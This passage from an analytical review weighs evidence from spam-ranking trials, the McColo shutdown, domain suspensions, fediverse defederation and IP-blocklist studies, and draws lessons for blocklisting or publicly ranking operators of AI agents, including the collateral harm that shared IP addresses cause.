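The effect also didn't clearly last. The estimated gap grew to about 37,000 messages per network in the fifth month, then shrank to about 13,000 in the seventh.

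### One experiment in several papers

Whinston's group wrote up this quasi-experiment more than once. *Reputation as Public Policy for Internet Security* (Tang, Linden and colleagues, 2012) reported the same 16% for the same eight countries. *Improving Internet Security through Mandatory Information Disclosure* (Tang and Whinston, 2015) described a public ranking site and a quasi-experiment on outgoing spam. The fullest later analysis, *Does reputational sanctions deter negligence in information security management?* (Tang and Whinston, 2020), again compared four countries with public lists of ten organisations each with four similar countries without lists. All of this work is best counted as one experiment. The 2020 paper looks more closely at who responded, but it does not independently confirm the 2013 result.

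Tang and Whinston found that organisations in the ranked countries cut their spam even if they never appeared on a list, but listed organisations cut it more. Large organisations responded more strongly than small ones, and so did networks that carry other networks' traffic. If this is right, ranking the operators of AI agents looks promising, since a few large services could account for much of the traffic. But small operators, who are harder to find anyway, would respond little.

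The comparison between listed and unlisted organisations warrants caution because an organisation often enters the top ten after an exceptionally bad month, and the next month would usually be better whether or not anyone published its name. The earlier analysis by Tang and colleagues also found no reliable extra effect for networks that were already in their country's top ten before the rankings started, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one.

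They did find that a network improved less when the worst offender in its country sent a very large amount of spam. The difference was small. For every extra million messages from the top spammer, the ranking's effect on each network weakened by about 200 messages a month, compared with a total effect of roughly 25,000 in the same calculation. The direction is plausible, though, because a company that sends a little spam can feel respectable next to one that sends millions of messages. A public list of agent operators with one extreme offender at the top might reassure the rest in the same way.

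### Private warnings against public reports

When an organisation appears in a public ranking, both it and the public learn that it has a problem. The first experiment could not separate the effect of informing the organisation from the effect of informing the public. *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016) separated them in a randomised trial on 7,919 American organisations.

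The researchers grouped the organisations in threes, matched by industry and size. In each group, one organisation received no report. Another received a private email with its spam volume, some of the addresses responsible and its rank among its peers. The third received a similar report and was told that anyone could look up its figures on a public website. The reports went out between January and March 2014.

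According to *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, Brooks's account for the university's business school, organisations that received a private report sent as much spam over six months as those that received none. Public reports had no effect on the smaller spammers either, but the quarter of organisations that had been sending the most spam cut it by about a third when their reports were public. Technology companies and service organisations such as banks, hospitals and universities responded most.

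This is the best evidence in the series that publicity itself matters, because the private and public groups received nearly the same information. It also makes one of Tang and Whinston's explanations harder to accept. They attributed the improvement among unlisted organisations mainly to greater awareness of security. Yet in the American trial, an organisation could receive an email with its own spam count and a list of the addresses responsible and still do nothing. It seems unlikely, then, that organisations elsewhere cleaned up their networks just because a website made them more aware of someone else's spam. If the improvement was real, fear of appearing on next month's list seems a more likely reason.

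The trial also has weaknesses. The effect appeared in one part of the sample, and He and colleagues used several methods, including machine learning, to study which organisations responded. The more subgroups researchers examine, the more likely one of them is to show an effect by luck. But large spammers are an obvious group to examine, and they also responded most in the earlier quasi-experiment, so luck is not the most natural explanation.

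He and colleagues also found that organisations influenced others in the same industry. The three members of each set came from the same industry, so this influence could affect the trial's comparisons. If a hospital that was told nothing cleaned up after a rival's report became public, comparing the two would understate the effect of publicity. All the spam data came from a single blocklist, so the trial could also miss spam that this list's traps did not catch.

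### The trial in six Asian countries and regions

The group then tried public reports on firms in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Macau. They found 1,262 firms that had their own autonomous system and a working email address, and randomly chose 631 to receive three emails each, in July, September and November 2017. The other 631 received nothing. The emails gave the firm's spam volume, the number of phishing sites on its network (fake pages that trick people into giving up passwords) and its rank among its peers. They also linked to a website where anyone could search for the same information.

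Unlike the American trial, this one had no group that received private reports, so it cannot show whether firms reacted to the information or to the publicity. Of the 565 firms the emails reached, 260 opened at least one and only 76 visited the website. Firms with no recorded spam or phishing were, if anything, slightly more likely to open the emails than firms with some.

*Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, by Zhuang, Choi and colleagues, measured spam with two blocklists and phishing with two other sources. On the larger blocklist, treated firms sent about 13% less spam than the comparison firms. On the smaller one, there was practically no difference. Neither phishing source showed an overall effect.

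Even the 13% estimate is fragile. *Information Disclosure and Security Policy Design* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018), an earlier analysis of the same trial, gives a fall of about 18%, but with weaker statistical support. If the emails had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference that large between 5% and 10% of the time, compared with just under 5%, the usual cut-off, for the later estimate. The two versions also treat zeros differently. Because a few firms sent enormous amounts of spam, the researchers used logarithms, and since zero has no logarithm, they first added a small number to every count, 0.01 in 2018 and 1 in the later version. This choice affected most of the data, because about 60% of the firms had no spam on the larger blocklist.

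The effect looks stronger among firms with recorded spam before the trial, which is somewhat reassuring because firms that sent no spam had none to cut. When the 231 treated firms in this group are compared with their 231 matched partners, the larger blocklist's data show a fall in spam of about 35%, close to the one-third cut among the worst American spammers. The smaller blocklist's data show a fall of about 12%, though the statistical evidence for it is weak.

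Choi and colleagues also calculated that spam fell by 44% at firms that opened an email and by 85% at firms that visited the website. These figures add no new evidence, because they were calculated by attributing the average effect across all treated firms to the minority that responded. The 85% figure also depends on the assumption that an email had no effect unless somebody clicked through to the site, but a manager could read the email, see the spam count and call the IT department without clicking on anything.

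The response seems to have faded quickly. Spam on the larger blocklist was about 15% lower after the first email, 16% lower after the second, and 7% lower after the third, and the last drop is indistinguishable from no change. Zhuang and colleagues think that firms stopped paying attention after a few months. The third email may have worked as well as the others, but the data contain no evidence that repeating a warning makes it more effective. On the researchers' combined measure of spam and phishing, treated firms improved by about half a place in their country's ranking.

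The journal version, *Understanding Security Vulnerability Awareness, Firm Incentives, and ICT Development in Pan-Asia* (Zhuang, Choi and colleagues, 2020), reports the same split result, with less spam on one source and no overall change in phishing. It adds that firms responded more where information technology was more developed, which the researchers attribute to better skills and resources. Public embarrassment achieves little if nobody at the firm knows how to find the infected computer.

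### Why web hosts ignored the phishing reports

The failure on phishing is probably the most useful finding for AI agents. Spam usually came from a firm's own machine after criminals had hijacked it. In the 2017 data, about 56% of the addresses sending spam belonged to machines known to be infected. A firm has its own reasons to clean up such a machine, because whoever controls it may also steal the firm's data.

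Phishing sites are different because the person behind one is often the web host's customer, and the victims are strangers. Choi and colleagues studied 319 phishing addresses that kept reappearing in the region and found that 58% used domains that the criminals had registered themselves or obtained from free hosting companies. The other 42% were on legitimate sites that criminals had broken into. Some hosts' terms of service make the customer responsible for whatever happens on the account.

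The researchers found no reduction in phishing among internet providers and web hosts. They did find one among other firms, though the evidence was only marginal in the conference version of the paper. Only 124 firms in the whole trial had a phishing site in any month of the year, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect among hosts.

Of the 46 treated firms that had phishing sites according to one source, six removed all of them within a month or two of opening an email or visiting the website. But phishing sites often disappear without any help from the host. Without a count of how many untreated firms lost all their phishing sites over a similar period, we can infer little about the effect of the emails.

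When a user of an agent service abuses a website, as in the ticket example, the service is in the same position as the web host. A public report that the assistant opened thousands of fake accounts might embarrass a large company with a consumer brand, but other buyers would also learn from it which assistant can get them extra tickets. The operator would have to give up income to fix the problem, whereas the medical centre only had to get two people to change their passwords.

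An agent that goes wrong by accident is closer to the spam case. Suppose an operator's agent malfunctions and reloads a small shop's pages thousands of times an hour. The operator gains nothing from this and may not know about it. The American trial suggests that a public report would be more likely than a private complaint to get the fault fixed, at least if the operator was one of the worst offenders.

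### Embarrassment is not loss of access

These experiments measured what publicity added to blocking, not the effect of blocklists themselves. The rankings drew on blocklist data, so receivers could already refuse mail from the listed addresses, both in the organisations that the researchers named and in the comparison groups. Much spam remained despite this, which suggests that blocking often put little pressure on organisations to reduce it. One reason may be that listing an infected office computer need not affect the separate server that sends the company's email.

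A deliberate spammer would also have responded differently. Someone who sells spamming services loses little from a high place in a spam ranking, and might even use it as an advertisement, but loses the whole business if mail stops arriving. Blocking could therefore work on spammers who do not care about publicity. It could also fail, because they have the most reason to move to a new address, while a hospital that wants to protect its reputation has no such reason. The trials do not show which prediction is right.

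They also provide no evidence on the most controversial part of group punishment, which is the harm to innocent members. SpamRankings.net named a whole network for what a few accounts had done, but the medical centre's other staff could still send email and its patients lost nothing, so nobody outside the security team had to care. If receivers had refused all the centre's mail until it found the compromised account, the staff might have pressed for a faster repair, or they might have got angry at the blocklist.

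A blocklist's maintainer could measure the benefit of a wider listing and its cost to bystanders with a fairly simple trial. The maintainer would take hosts whose records already justify a wider listing, choose half at random to receive it immediately, and give the others a month's warning first. The trial would compare how many abusive customers each group expelled and how much legitimate mail bounced in the meantime.

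## What happened when hosts and servers were cut off

The spam rankings could only embarrass organisations. Disconnection is much harsher because other networks stop carrying any traffic for a host or server, including that of customers who did nothing wrong. The people who impose it choose their targets, so the evidence comes from comparing abuse before and after a disconnection rather than from randomised trials.

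A fall in abuse after a disconnection can have three causes. Suppose many websites block the assistant in the ticket example, and the number of fake accounts on the ticket site then halves. *Deterrence* means somebody chose to behave better, for example because the operator began policing its users so that the sites would lift the block. *Incapacitation* means the abusers would like to carry on but have lost the tools they need, at least until they can replace them. *Displacement* means they have moved to another assistant or another site, so total abuse may not have fallen. The same sanction can deter a host from keeping spammers as customers and displace the spammers to another host.

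### Pressure on large providers

An early case comes from Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups that predates the web and whose servers copy messages from one another. In the 1990s, a loose group of volunteer administrators developed a sanction they called the Usenet Death Penalty. If an internet provider tolerated spammers, they used a program to issue a cancel message for every post from that provider. Servers that honoured these messages deleted all the provider's posts, including legitimate ones.

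On Friday 1 August 1997 the volunteers imposed the penalty on UUNET, a major American provider, for failing to stop spam from its dial-up accounts, according to CNN's *SPAMMING LEADS TO UUNET 'DEATH PENALTY'* (1997). The following Tuesday, UUNET (1997) announced measures to make spam harder to post and easier to trace. The volunteers lifted the penalty that month. In *Vigilantes Grant UUNET Stay of Execution* (1997), their spokesman credited UUNET's own action, restraint among its users, cancelling and filtering by other servers, and spammers moving to other services. His explanation combined deterrence, incapacitation and displacement, and did not specify how much each contributed.

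A threat against Excite@Home, another large provider, is easier to interpret because the volunteers never carried it out. The Register's *Excite@Home escapes Usenet Death Penalty* (2000) reports early estimates that spam from the provider's network had fallen to a tenth of the previous week's level. The volunteers withdrew the threat but warned that they would act without notice if the abuse returned within a month. Nobody had cancelled the provider's posts, so the fall must have come from something the provider or its users did. The threat may not have frightened the spammers, who had been exploiting a technical loophole in the network and would have lost their means of posting if the provider closed it. The estimate covers only a week and doesn't show whether they found another network.

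The threat worked even though some large providers would not enforce it. Internet News' *Usenet Death Penalty Called for @Home* predicted that tens of thousands of servers would honour the cancel messages, but EarthLink and America Online ignored them. It also reported that closing the loophole might be expensive and require new hardware. @Home evidently preferred that expense to having its customers' posts disappear from much of Usenet. This fits the theory that a host with many honest customers has the most to lose.

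The volunteers also found that cleaning up after a provider weakens its reasons to act. The year after the UUNET case, some of them stopped cancelling spam because too many providers relied on them to do it, as one complained in Internet News' *Anti-Spam Moratorium Targets ISPs*. Websites that quietly filter out abusive agents could have the same effect on the agents' operators, who would receive fewer complaints and feel less pressure to fix anything.

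### The shutdown of McColo

McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, was a very different kind of target. Its customers included sites with child sexual abuse images, fake pharmacies and the controllers of several *botnets*, which are networks of computers that criminals have hijacked with malicious software. Complaints had achieved nothing, according to Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*

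Most of the spam came from the addresses of infected computers around the world, not from McColo's own. A spammer who rented a botnet logged in to a control server at McColo, which divided the work among these computers. The largest of these botnets was Srizbi. In *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer* (2009), Stern, who worked for an email security company, estimated that it had sent as many as 80 billion messages a day at its peak, or 60% of the world's spam. Its owners directed at least 260,000 infected machines from only about 25 servers at McColo.

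Blocklists of sending addresses did not catch this arrangement. Hurricane Electric, one of the two companies that connected McColo to the rest of the internet, monitored such lists. In *How Can So Much Spam Come From One Place?* (2008), its director of infrastructure told Krebs that the lists would not have flagged the control servers. A website that judges agents by the addresses they connect from would likewise miss an operator who directed them from somewhere else.

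Krebs investigated McColo for the *Washington Post*, which showed the findings to McColo's two providers, Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing. Both cut McColo off on 11 November 2008. Hurricane Electric said it had not seen a convincing overall picture until then, but a security researcher told Krebs he doubted that either provider had been unaware. The blocklist organisation Spamhaus complained in *Another one bytes the dust* that it and others had been warning about McColo for several years. Prosecutors had not charged the company with any crime, and a federal official told Krebs that it had been difficult to build a case that would convince a jury. The two private companies thus acted within a day and without a hearing, after public authorities had been unable or unwilling to act.

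Spam fell immediately. On Saturday 15 November, McColo found a reseller that connected it to the European network Telia, and the infected computers began sending spam again. Spamhaus says Telia ended the connection within hours, while Krebs says it ended on Sunday. The security company FireEye estimated that during the reconnection, the criminals behind another botnet, Rustock, regained control of 10,000 to 15,000 of its roughly 100,000 machines.

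That weekend is good evidence that spam fell because the cutoff incapacitated the botnets. If their operators had stopped out of fear, a few hours of renewed access would not have led them to start again.

Srizbi's owners had prepared for losing their servers. The infected machines could generate a list of random-looking domain names and try each one until they reached a new control server. FireEye's researchers worked out the names and registered them first, but gave up when the cost became too high. The owners then registered some of the names and set up servers in Estonia. Some 100,000 infected machines connected over about 13 hours, according to The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008). The owners had sent out new instructions only for spam aimed at Russian speakers when somebody took the Estonian servers offline too.

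The shutdown also had drawbacks. Spamhaus expected the gangs to send out more malware to replace the computers they had lost, and assumed that any police investigations into McColo's customers had suffered. Stern linked all four of McColo's address blocks to illicit activity, which suggests the company had few innocent customers, but neither Stern nor Clayton counted them.

### Why reports of the fall ranged from 5% to 90%

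Spamhaus noted that organisations had reported falls in spam of between 5% and 90%. Its own figure, based on attempts to deliver spam, was about 60%. Stern reported two-thirds, and Google (2009) reported 70%. Spamhaus thought that natural variation between mail providers could not explain the whole range, and that the low figures came from organisations that counted spam only after blocklists had refused most of the botnets' messages.

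An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a mail provider receives 1,000 spam messages an hour, 800 from botnets and 200 from other senders. Its blocklist stops 98% of the botnet messages and none of the others, so 216 get through. A shutdown then removes three-quarters of the botnet messages. Attempts fall by 60%, from 1,000 to 400, but recipients would notice only the drop in messages that get past the blocklist, from 216 to 204, or about 6%.

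Clayton's data from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, covering 6 October to 24 November 2008, show that simple spam filters caught much less after the shutdown. One filter, applied to some customers' mail, rejected messages to nonexistent addresses. It had discarded up to 900,000 messages on some days before the shutdown, but discarded only about 50,000 a day afterwards. Blocklist rejections also fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole, although the provider was adjusting its blocklist filter at the time and usable figures exist only for the first half of November. The botnets had evidently sent a lot of the crude spam that simple filters catch, so filters that examined message content became relatively more important.

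The benefits of cutting off an abusive host depend on how well its victims were already protected. The change might be barely noticeable for a large ticket site that already blocks most abusive agents, but substantial for a small shop without such defences. Evaluations of a disconnection should count both attempted and successful abuse.

### How quickly the spam came back

In December 2008 a security firm quoted in eWeek's *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback* put spam at about 40% of its September level, double the late-November level. In January Google reported that spam had grown by 156% since November. If that growth started from a level 70% below normal, spam had returned to about 77% of its earlier volume. Stern and the security firm MessageLabs dated the full recovery to February, while Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) dated it to the second half of March. Spamhaus's chief information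 officer agreed with Google that spam had returned to its earlier level.

If spam fell by 65% and then climbed back in a straight line over three to four months, the shutdown prevented about as much spam as the world normally received in four to six weeks. That is a large benefit from a decision by two companies, but it was temporary. The estimate assumes that spam would otherwise have stayed level, which we can't verify because there is no unaffected internet for comparison.

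Spam returned more quickly on some networks than on others. *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) tracked the spam that reached several networks. At a site on a scientific research network, spam had almost returned to its old level by April 2009. At a medium-sized company in Tokyo, it was still at about half its peak more than four months after the shutdown and remained lower in early May.

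It is less clear which botnets were sending the spam by then. Stern found that Srizbi was again responsible for 60% of spam by early February. At the Tokyo company, Srizbi's share was only 2% to 8% in the first three months of 2009, down from 30% to 45% the previous spring and summer. Both findings could be accurate, because Stern counted connections to a network of spam traps and botnets do not send equally to every address. But the difference between them makes it risky to generalise from either one.

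Part of the recovery probably came from spammers moving to other botnets. Spammers usually rented botnets from somebody else, and Sophos, a security company, described the rental websites as so easy to use that switching took hardly any effort. Sophos believed that many spammers did switch, and Mori and colleagues also suggest this. At the Tokyo company, the share of spam from other Windows computers rose from between 51% and 60% to between 85% and 90%, but this is weak evidence of switching because the share would have risen anyway when Srizbi's messages disappeared. Those other computers sent the company 10.7 to 13.3 million spam messages a month before the shutdown and 9.5 to 12.2 million afterwards. Other botnets had therefore not replaced the spam lost from Srizbi there, although the number was rising by March.

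There is little evidence that cutting off hosts deterred other hosts or spammers. Intercage (also known as Atrivo), another American host of botnet controllers, lost its connections in October 2008, before McColo did. According to Spamhaus, many of the control servers at McColo had originally been at Intercage. McColo kept hosting such customers after Intercage was cut off, and after its own disconnection Spamhaus saw some of them moving to hosts in Russia. Google suspected that spammers had become more cautious, perhaps by running their botnets below full capacity to avoid drawing attention to a new host. If so, the shutdown changed their methods more than it deterred them from sending spam.

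Stern argues that cleaning the infected computers worked better than removing the control servers. In February 2009 Microsoft updated its malware removal tool to recognise Srizbi and removed nearly all the infections within weeks. Stern's figures show total spam falling to the level of mid-2007. This conflicts with Google's finding that spam was back at its earlier level in late March, and Stern wrote too soon to know whether the improvement would last. Stern's argument is still plausible, because Srizbi's owners could rent new servers in two weeks but had spent more than a year infecting computers. An abusive agent operator can probably replace rented servers just as easily. Old, trusted accounts on the target websites might take much longer to rebuild, so closing them could hurt the operator more than blocking the host.

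### Spammers who changed their domain names

Spam that advertises a website usually needs a working domain name as well as a server. A *registry* manages all the names with a particular ending, such as .cn for China, and *registrars* sell them to the public. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) examined what spammers did when one registry tightened its rules and when one registrar began suspending illegal pharmacies' domain names.

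For much of 2007 and 2008, a .cn domain name cost one yuan, or 10 to 15 US cents, and buyers needed little documentation. In December 2009 the Chinese registry began to require paper documents and restricted who could buy names. The lowest price rose to about 10 dollars. Spammers stopped registering .cn names almost immediately, used up their stockpile in about six weeks, and then switched to Russia's .ru. By early 2010 they were registering about as many .ru names as they previously had .cn names. The total volume of spam did not change.

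A 10-dollar fee drove spammers out of .cn very effectively, but only because they could get cheap names elsewhere, so almost all of its effect was to move them. This shows the limits of the entry fee that economists propose to discourage people from changing names. If one cloud company or agent directory made it expensive to register a new agent, abusive operators would have the same reason to move to a cheaper one. Liu and colleagues think a higher minimum price worldwide would probably discourage spammers, though it would also raise the price for everyone else who buys a domain.

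The second intervention targeted individual domain names. In September 2010 eNom, a registrar with more than 8% of the world market, agreed to work with LegitScript, a company that checks online pharmacies. Liu and colleagues identified 14,286 .com names that spammers had used to advertise pharmacies that autumn, and 1,223 of them were registered with eNom. By late January eNom had suspended 825 of these, or 67%, and another 151 had moved to other registrars. Over three days in October, a single pharmacy network transferred 100 of its names to one competitor, apparently to save them from suspension.

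Those suspensions cost the spammers names they had paid for, but the 67% figure exaggerates the effect. Of the pharmacy names at other registrars, 47% also disappeared before they were due to expire, so many of eNom's would probably have disappeared without the agreement. eNom also suspended most of the 825 names on 22 December, at least seven weeks after the last spam in the sample. Earlier research on one botnet found that spammers used each name for less than six days on average, so most of eNom's suspensions may have removed names that the spammers had already stopped using.

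Agents can probably work through names and accounts at least as fast. If an abusive operator uses each new identity for a single afternoon, a list that takes a week to add it will punish nobody, even if the entry is accurate. eNom had also sold only 9% of the pharmacy names, so even a perfect and immediate response from eNom would have left the rest untouched.

### Social media servers that block each other

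The *fediverse* is a network of independently run social media servers, many of which use Mastodon software. People on different servers can talk to each other, much as people with different email providers can. An administrator cannot punish a user on another server but can block the whole server, which is called *defederation*. In *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024) studied what happened to people on both sides of 214 such blocks.

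They looked only at accounts that had replied to someone on the other server before the block, since these had lost a connection they used. They matched each one with a similar account that no block had affected, based on:

- how much it had posted, both over three months and recently
- how many replies it had sent to other servers, and to how many servers
- how many active accounts its own server had.

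The study discarded accounts without a close match, leaving 258 accounts on blocked servers and 150 on blocking servers. It then compared the 13 weeks before each block with the 13 weeks after.

Activity on the blocked servers fell by about 21% relative to the matched accounts, with a margin of error from about 11% to 31%. Colglazier and colleagues found no measurable effect on the blocking servers, and they conclude that administrators can block other servers to protect their own users without discouraging those users from posting.

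That conclusion may be right, but it is less certain than the estimate for the blocked servers. The best estimate for the blocking servers was a fall of about 8%, but the margin of error ranges from a fall of 22% to a rise of 7%, so the effect could be as large as the one on the blocked servers. A simpler comparison supports the conclusion better. Over the three months after the block, the typical account on a blocking server posted 54.5 fewer messages, and its matched accounts posted 53.5 fewer.

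Colglazier and colleagues also used software to score how rude or disrespectful each post was. Neither group became measurably more or less toxic, so there was no sign of the backlash that some theories of collective punishment predict, or that the blocks made users more polite. Users of a blocked server are not automatically told about the block or the reason for it, so it would be surprising if they had changed their behaviour in response.

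Much of the 21% fall in activity may be collateral damage. The study selected accounts that had talked to people on the blocking server, whether or not they had abused anyone. Some may have provoked the block, but others probably just lost contact with their friends. The study also excluded accounts whose servers had gone through blocks on more than one day, which would remove many users of the most notorious servers. Some people may have moved to new accounts elsewhere and kept posting as much as ever, which would still count as a fall in activity.

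When administrators share their blocklists, many servers can end up blocking the same one. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 published the list of servers they blocked, and only 169 of those gave reasons. Spam was the most common reason, followed by harassment and automated bots, but 40 of the 169 also cited Facebook or its owner, Meta. This suggests that some administrators block a company they dislike as well as servers that cause trouble.

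Zhang and colleagues also compared five widely used shared lists. They didn't count how many servers the lists had in common or track what happened to servers after a listing, so the study cannot show how much harm a shared listing does. The lists' rules do show a good deal of disagreement. One list includes a server only if at least 15 of 27 other lists block it, so 14 administrators could consider a server dangerous without getting it listed. Another requires agreement among 51% of its sources. Two of the five lists are subsets of two others, so a server that appears on both a list and its subset has not failed two independent checks.

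The 12 people whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed, nearly all of them moderators, disagreed about the risk of wrongful blocks. One thought they were a minor problem because someone would ask about the block and the moderator could reverse it. Others worried about small new servers that were still learning to moderate, or refused to apply a stranger's moral judgement to a whole community. Two wanted to block mastodon.social, a very large server that they considered badly moderated, but that would have cut their own users off from a huge number of people. The same reluctance could protect a very large cloud company or AI assistant from being blocked.

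## Measuring who is wrongly blocked

Blocklist keepers list an internet address because someone used it for abuse, but other people may share that address, or an internet provider may later assign it to a different customer. Engineers call both practices *address reuse*. In *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020) measured how often blocklists include reused addresses. They collected 151 public blocklists over 83 days in 2019 and 2020 and searched for reused addresses among the 2.2 million listed.

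The researchers looked for addresses with several users at once on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose members give each other contact details for other members. These details are an IP address and a port number, which works like an extension on an office phone line. The researchers' program requested contacts from one member, then from each of those contacts, and so on. An address that appeared with two different ports could have two users or one user whose port had changed, so the program sent a short message to every known port at that address. The researchers counted the address as shared if at least two members with different identity numbers answered.

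To find addresses that change hands, the researchers used records from RIPE Atlas, a project whose volunteers attach small measuring devices to their internet connections. The records show which public address each device had at any time. Of 15,703 devices, 629 had at least eight addresses on the same network over 16 months and received a new one about once a day or more often. The researchers assumed that the whole range of 256 addresses around each of these devices' addresses changed hands just as quickly.

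| | Several users at once | New user about every day |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklists with at least one such address | 60% | 53% |
| Different addresses found on blocklists | 29,700 | 22,700 |
| Listings, counting each blocklist separately | 45,100 | 30,600 |
| Average time on a blocklist | 10 days | 3 days |
| Share that left the blocklist within two days | 60% | 77.5% |

The percentages in the first row sound more alarming than they should because a blocklist with one reused address among thousands counts as much as one full of them. Ten blocklists contained about two-thirds of the listings of simultaneously shared addresses. The two groups together make up at most 2.4% of all listed addresses. The true share is probably much higher, because the first method detects only BitTorrent users and the second covers only places with a measuring device, mostly in Europe and North America.

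Ramanathan and colleagues also report that a listing can affect as many as 78 users for as long as 44 days. These are separate maximums and may not describe the same address. The program found only two users at 68.5% of the shared addresses, and many of these may be homes with two computers. But the 78 includes only BitTorrent users, and some listings may have lasted longer than 44 days, which was the length of the longer observation period.

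Addresses that change hands daily leave blocklists sooner, but even a short listing can mostly block the wrong customers. If an address moves to a new customer every day, a three-day listing affects the abuser for about one day and other customers for the next two. Meanwhile, the abuser's infected computer can continue the abuse from a new, unlisted address.

### When websites use email blocklists

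A listing hurts people only if someone acts on it. In email, blocking a home IP address often does little harm, because most people send mail through their provider's servers rather than directly from their own computers. Spamhaus encourages internet providers to submit the changing IP addresses they assign to homes to one of its lists, so that receivers can refuse mail sent directly from those addresses.

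The same listing can do much more damage if a website uses it to screen visitors. Ramanathan and colleagues describe someone who kept having to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots, because another person at the same IP address was sending spam. The websites all used Cloudflare, a company that delivers and filters traffic for about a fifth of all websites. The advice on its user forum was to reset the device or ask the provider for a new address, but a new address can be expensive or impossible to get. Blocklists for AI agents would screen web traffic, so they could cause this kind of harm even if they copied the methods of email blocklists.

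Ramanathan and colleagues surveyed 65 network operators in 2019 about how they use blocklists. Of these, 85% used lists from outside their own organisation, and 59% used lists to block traffic directly. About a third fed listings into a system that also uses other evidence. On average, respondents subscribed to two paid lists and ten public ones.

Many operators knew about the problem. Only 34 answered the questions about reused addresses, but 26 of them thought that changing addresses made blocklists less accurate, and 19 thought that large-scale address sharing did. Some manually overrode listings in ranges where they believed addresses changed hands. One checked its own addresses against blocklists before giving them to new customers. The respondents were volunteers from engineers' mailing lists, so they may be better informed than the average operator.

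APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020) suggests keeping a separate "greylist" of reused addresses. Visitors whose address appears on both the greylist and the blocklist would go through extra checks, so a website could act on a listing without refusing everyone at the address.

### Thousands of people behind one address

The BitTorrent study mostly found small groups of users, but some addresses serve far more people. The older and still widely used version of internet addressing has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries had run out of unallocated ones by the early 2010s. Many internet providers now put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one public address, a practice called *carrier-grade NAT* (network address translation, which a home router also does for the devices in one household). Customers don't choose this and usually don't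 know about it.

In October 2025 Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, described how Cloudflare identifies these addresses. They first put together a set of examples from public evidence:

- They used more than 9,000 RIPE Atlas devices to trace the path from a customer's connection to its public address. If the path passed through an address from a range reserved for carrier-grade NAT, the customer was probably behind one.
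- They searched the names that providers give their addresses for terms such as "cgnat", and checked that the providers really used the technology.
- They collected addresses of VPNs and proxies, which also put many users behind one address but usually with the users' knowledge. Some came from public directories and others from subscribing to the services.

This gave them more than 200,000 carrier-grade NAT addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses and nearly 900,000 ordinary ones. They then trained a machine-learning model to distinguish the three groups by their web traffic. Traffic from a shared address tends to come from a greater variety of software and go to a wider range of unrelated websites. The model classified 98% of the test addresses correctly. But the test examples came from the same public evidence as the training examples, so the model could be less accurate for providers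 that leave no such evidence.

Cloudflare's customers rate-limited the carrier-grade NAT addresses three times as often as other addresses. A *rate limit* caps how many requests an address may make in a given time. Yet on average, Cloudflare classified only 7% of the requests from a carrier-grade NAT address as coming from bots, compared with 13.1% for other addresses. The data are from December 2024 and January 2025.

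The difference in average bot rates may make the shared addresses look cleaner than they are. The medians were almost the same, at 4.8% for carrier-grade NAT and 4.7% for other addresses. Some of the other addresses sent only bot traffic, which raised their average, while a shared address nearly always mixes bots with people. A shared address can also send more bot requests in total. For example, 7% of 10,000 requests is 700, while 13.1% of 100 is about 13. A website that counts bad requests per address would have reason to consider the shared one worse.

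The rate limits may therefore reflect the volume of requests from an address more than suspicion of it. Suppose a shop allows each address 100 requests a minute. One person at home will rarely reach that limit, but 60 people sharing an address will exceed it if each makes two requests a minute, so the shop will block them even though it applies the same limit to every address.

Cloudflare also supplied the bot scores and the tools its customers use to set rate limits. Giotsas and Fayed say that the company's bot detection does not have this bias and attribute the problem to customers' rules. They may be right, but they published no data that would let an outsider check, and the company has an interest in the answer.

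### Why Africa and South Asia are most exposed

Registries gave out the largest blocks of addresses decades ago, mainly to organisations in North America and Europe. Giotsas and Fayed find that the number of internet users per address is highest in large parts of Africa and South Asia. Many people there also connect through mobile networks, where carrier-grade NAT is common. More providers use it in Africa, and they put more customers behind each address. A rule that treats all addresses equally can therefore harm people in Lagos more than people in London.

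*Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in data from Akamai, another company that delivers websites' content. The method uses only the number of requests an address makes each hour. One household's traffic is erratic, but the combined traffic of many households forms a smooth daily wave. The researchers counted an address as massively shared if its traffic over three weekdays closely fitted such a wave. When they added up the traffic of individual households, it usually took 45 to 160 households to get a close enough fit.

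By this measure, 1.6% of active addresses sent 41.1% of all requests in July 2025. Their share of requests was more than half in Africa and Asia, compared with 29% in Europe and 32% in North America, and it was 97% in Somalia. Worldwide, the share rose from 36% in January 2024 to 45% in October 2025.

The 1.6% figure for addresses is less reliable than the 41.1% figure for requests. When Hsu and colleagues tested the method on networks where each address should belong to a single customer, it classified up to 2% of addresses as massively shared. Some of these addresses may really have had many users, as public Wi-Fi does, but misclassified homes could still make up a large part of the 1.6%. Those homes could hardly account for 41% of the requests, though, because an ordinary home sends few.

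The shortage of addresses may not fully explain which countries are most exposed. In *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, Habib, Singanamalla, Fayed and colleagues examined one day of Cloudflare's traffic from February 2025, excluding bots, and found that 5% of addresses sent 55% of the requests. Four of the five countries where traffic was most concentrated on a few addresses were in sub-Saharan Africa, but concentration had little to do with how many addresses a country had per person. The team concludes that we can't tell in advance who is most exposed to collateral damage.

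However, concentration is an imperfect measure of sharing. If a provider put exactly 100 customers behind every address, traffic would be spread evenly and the country would look as if nobody shared an address. The study is therefore weak evidence against the shortage explanation. The finding that people in Africa are unusually exposed is much better supported, since it appears in both companies' data.

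### Three kinds of listing error

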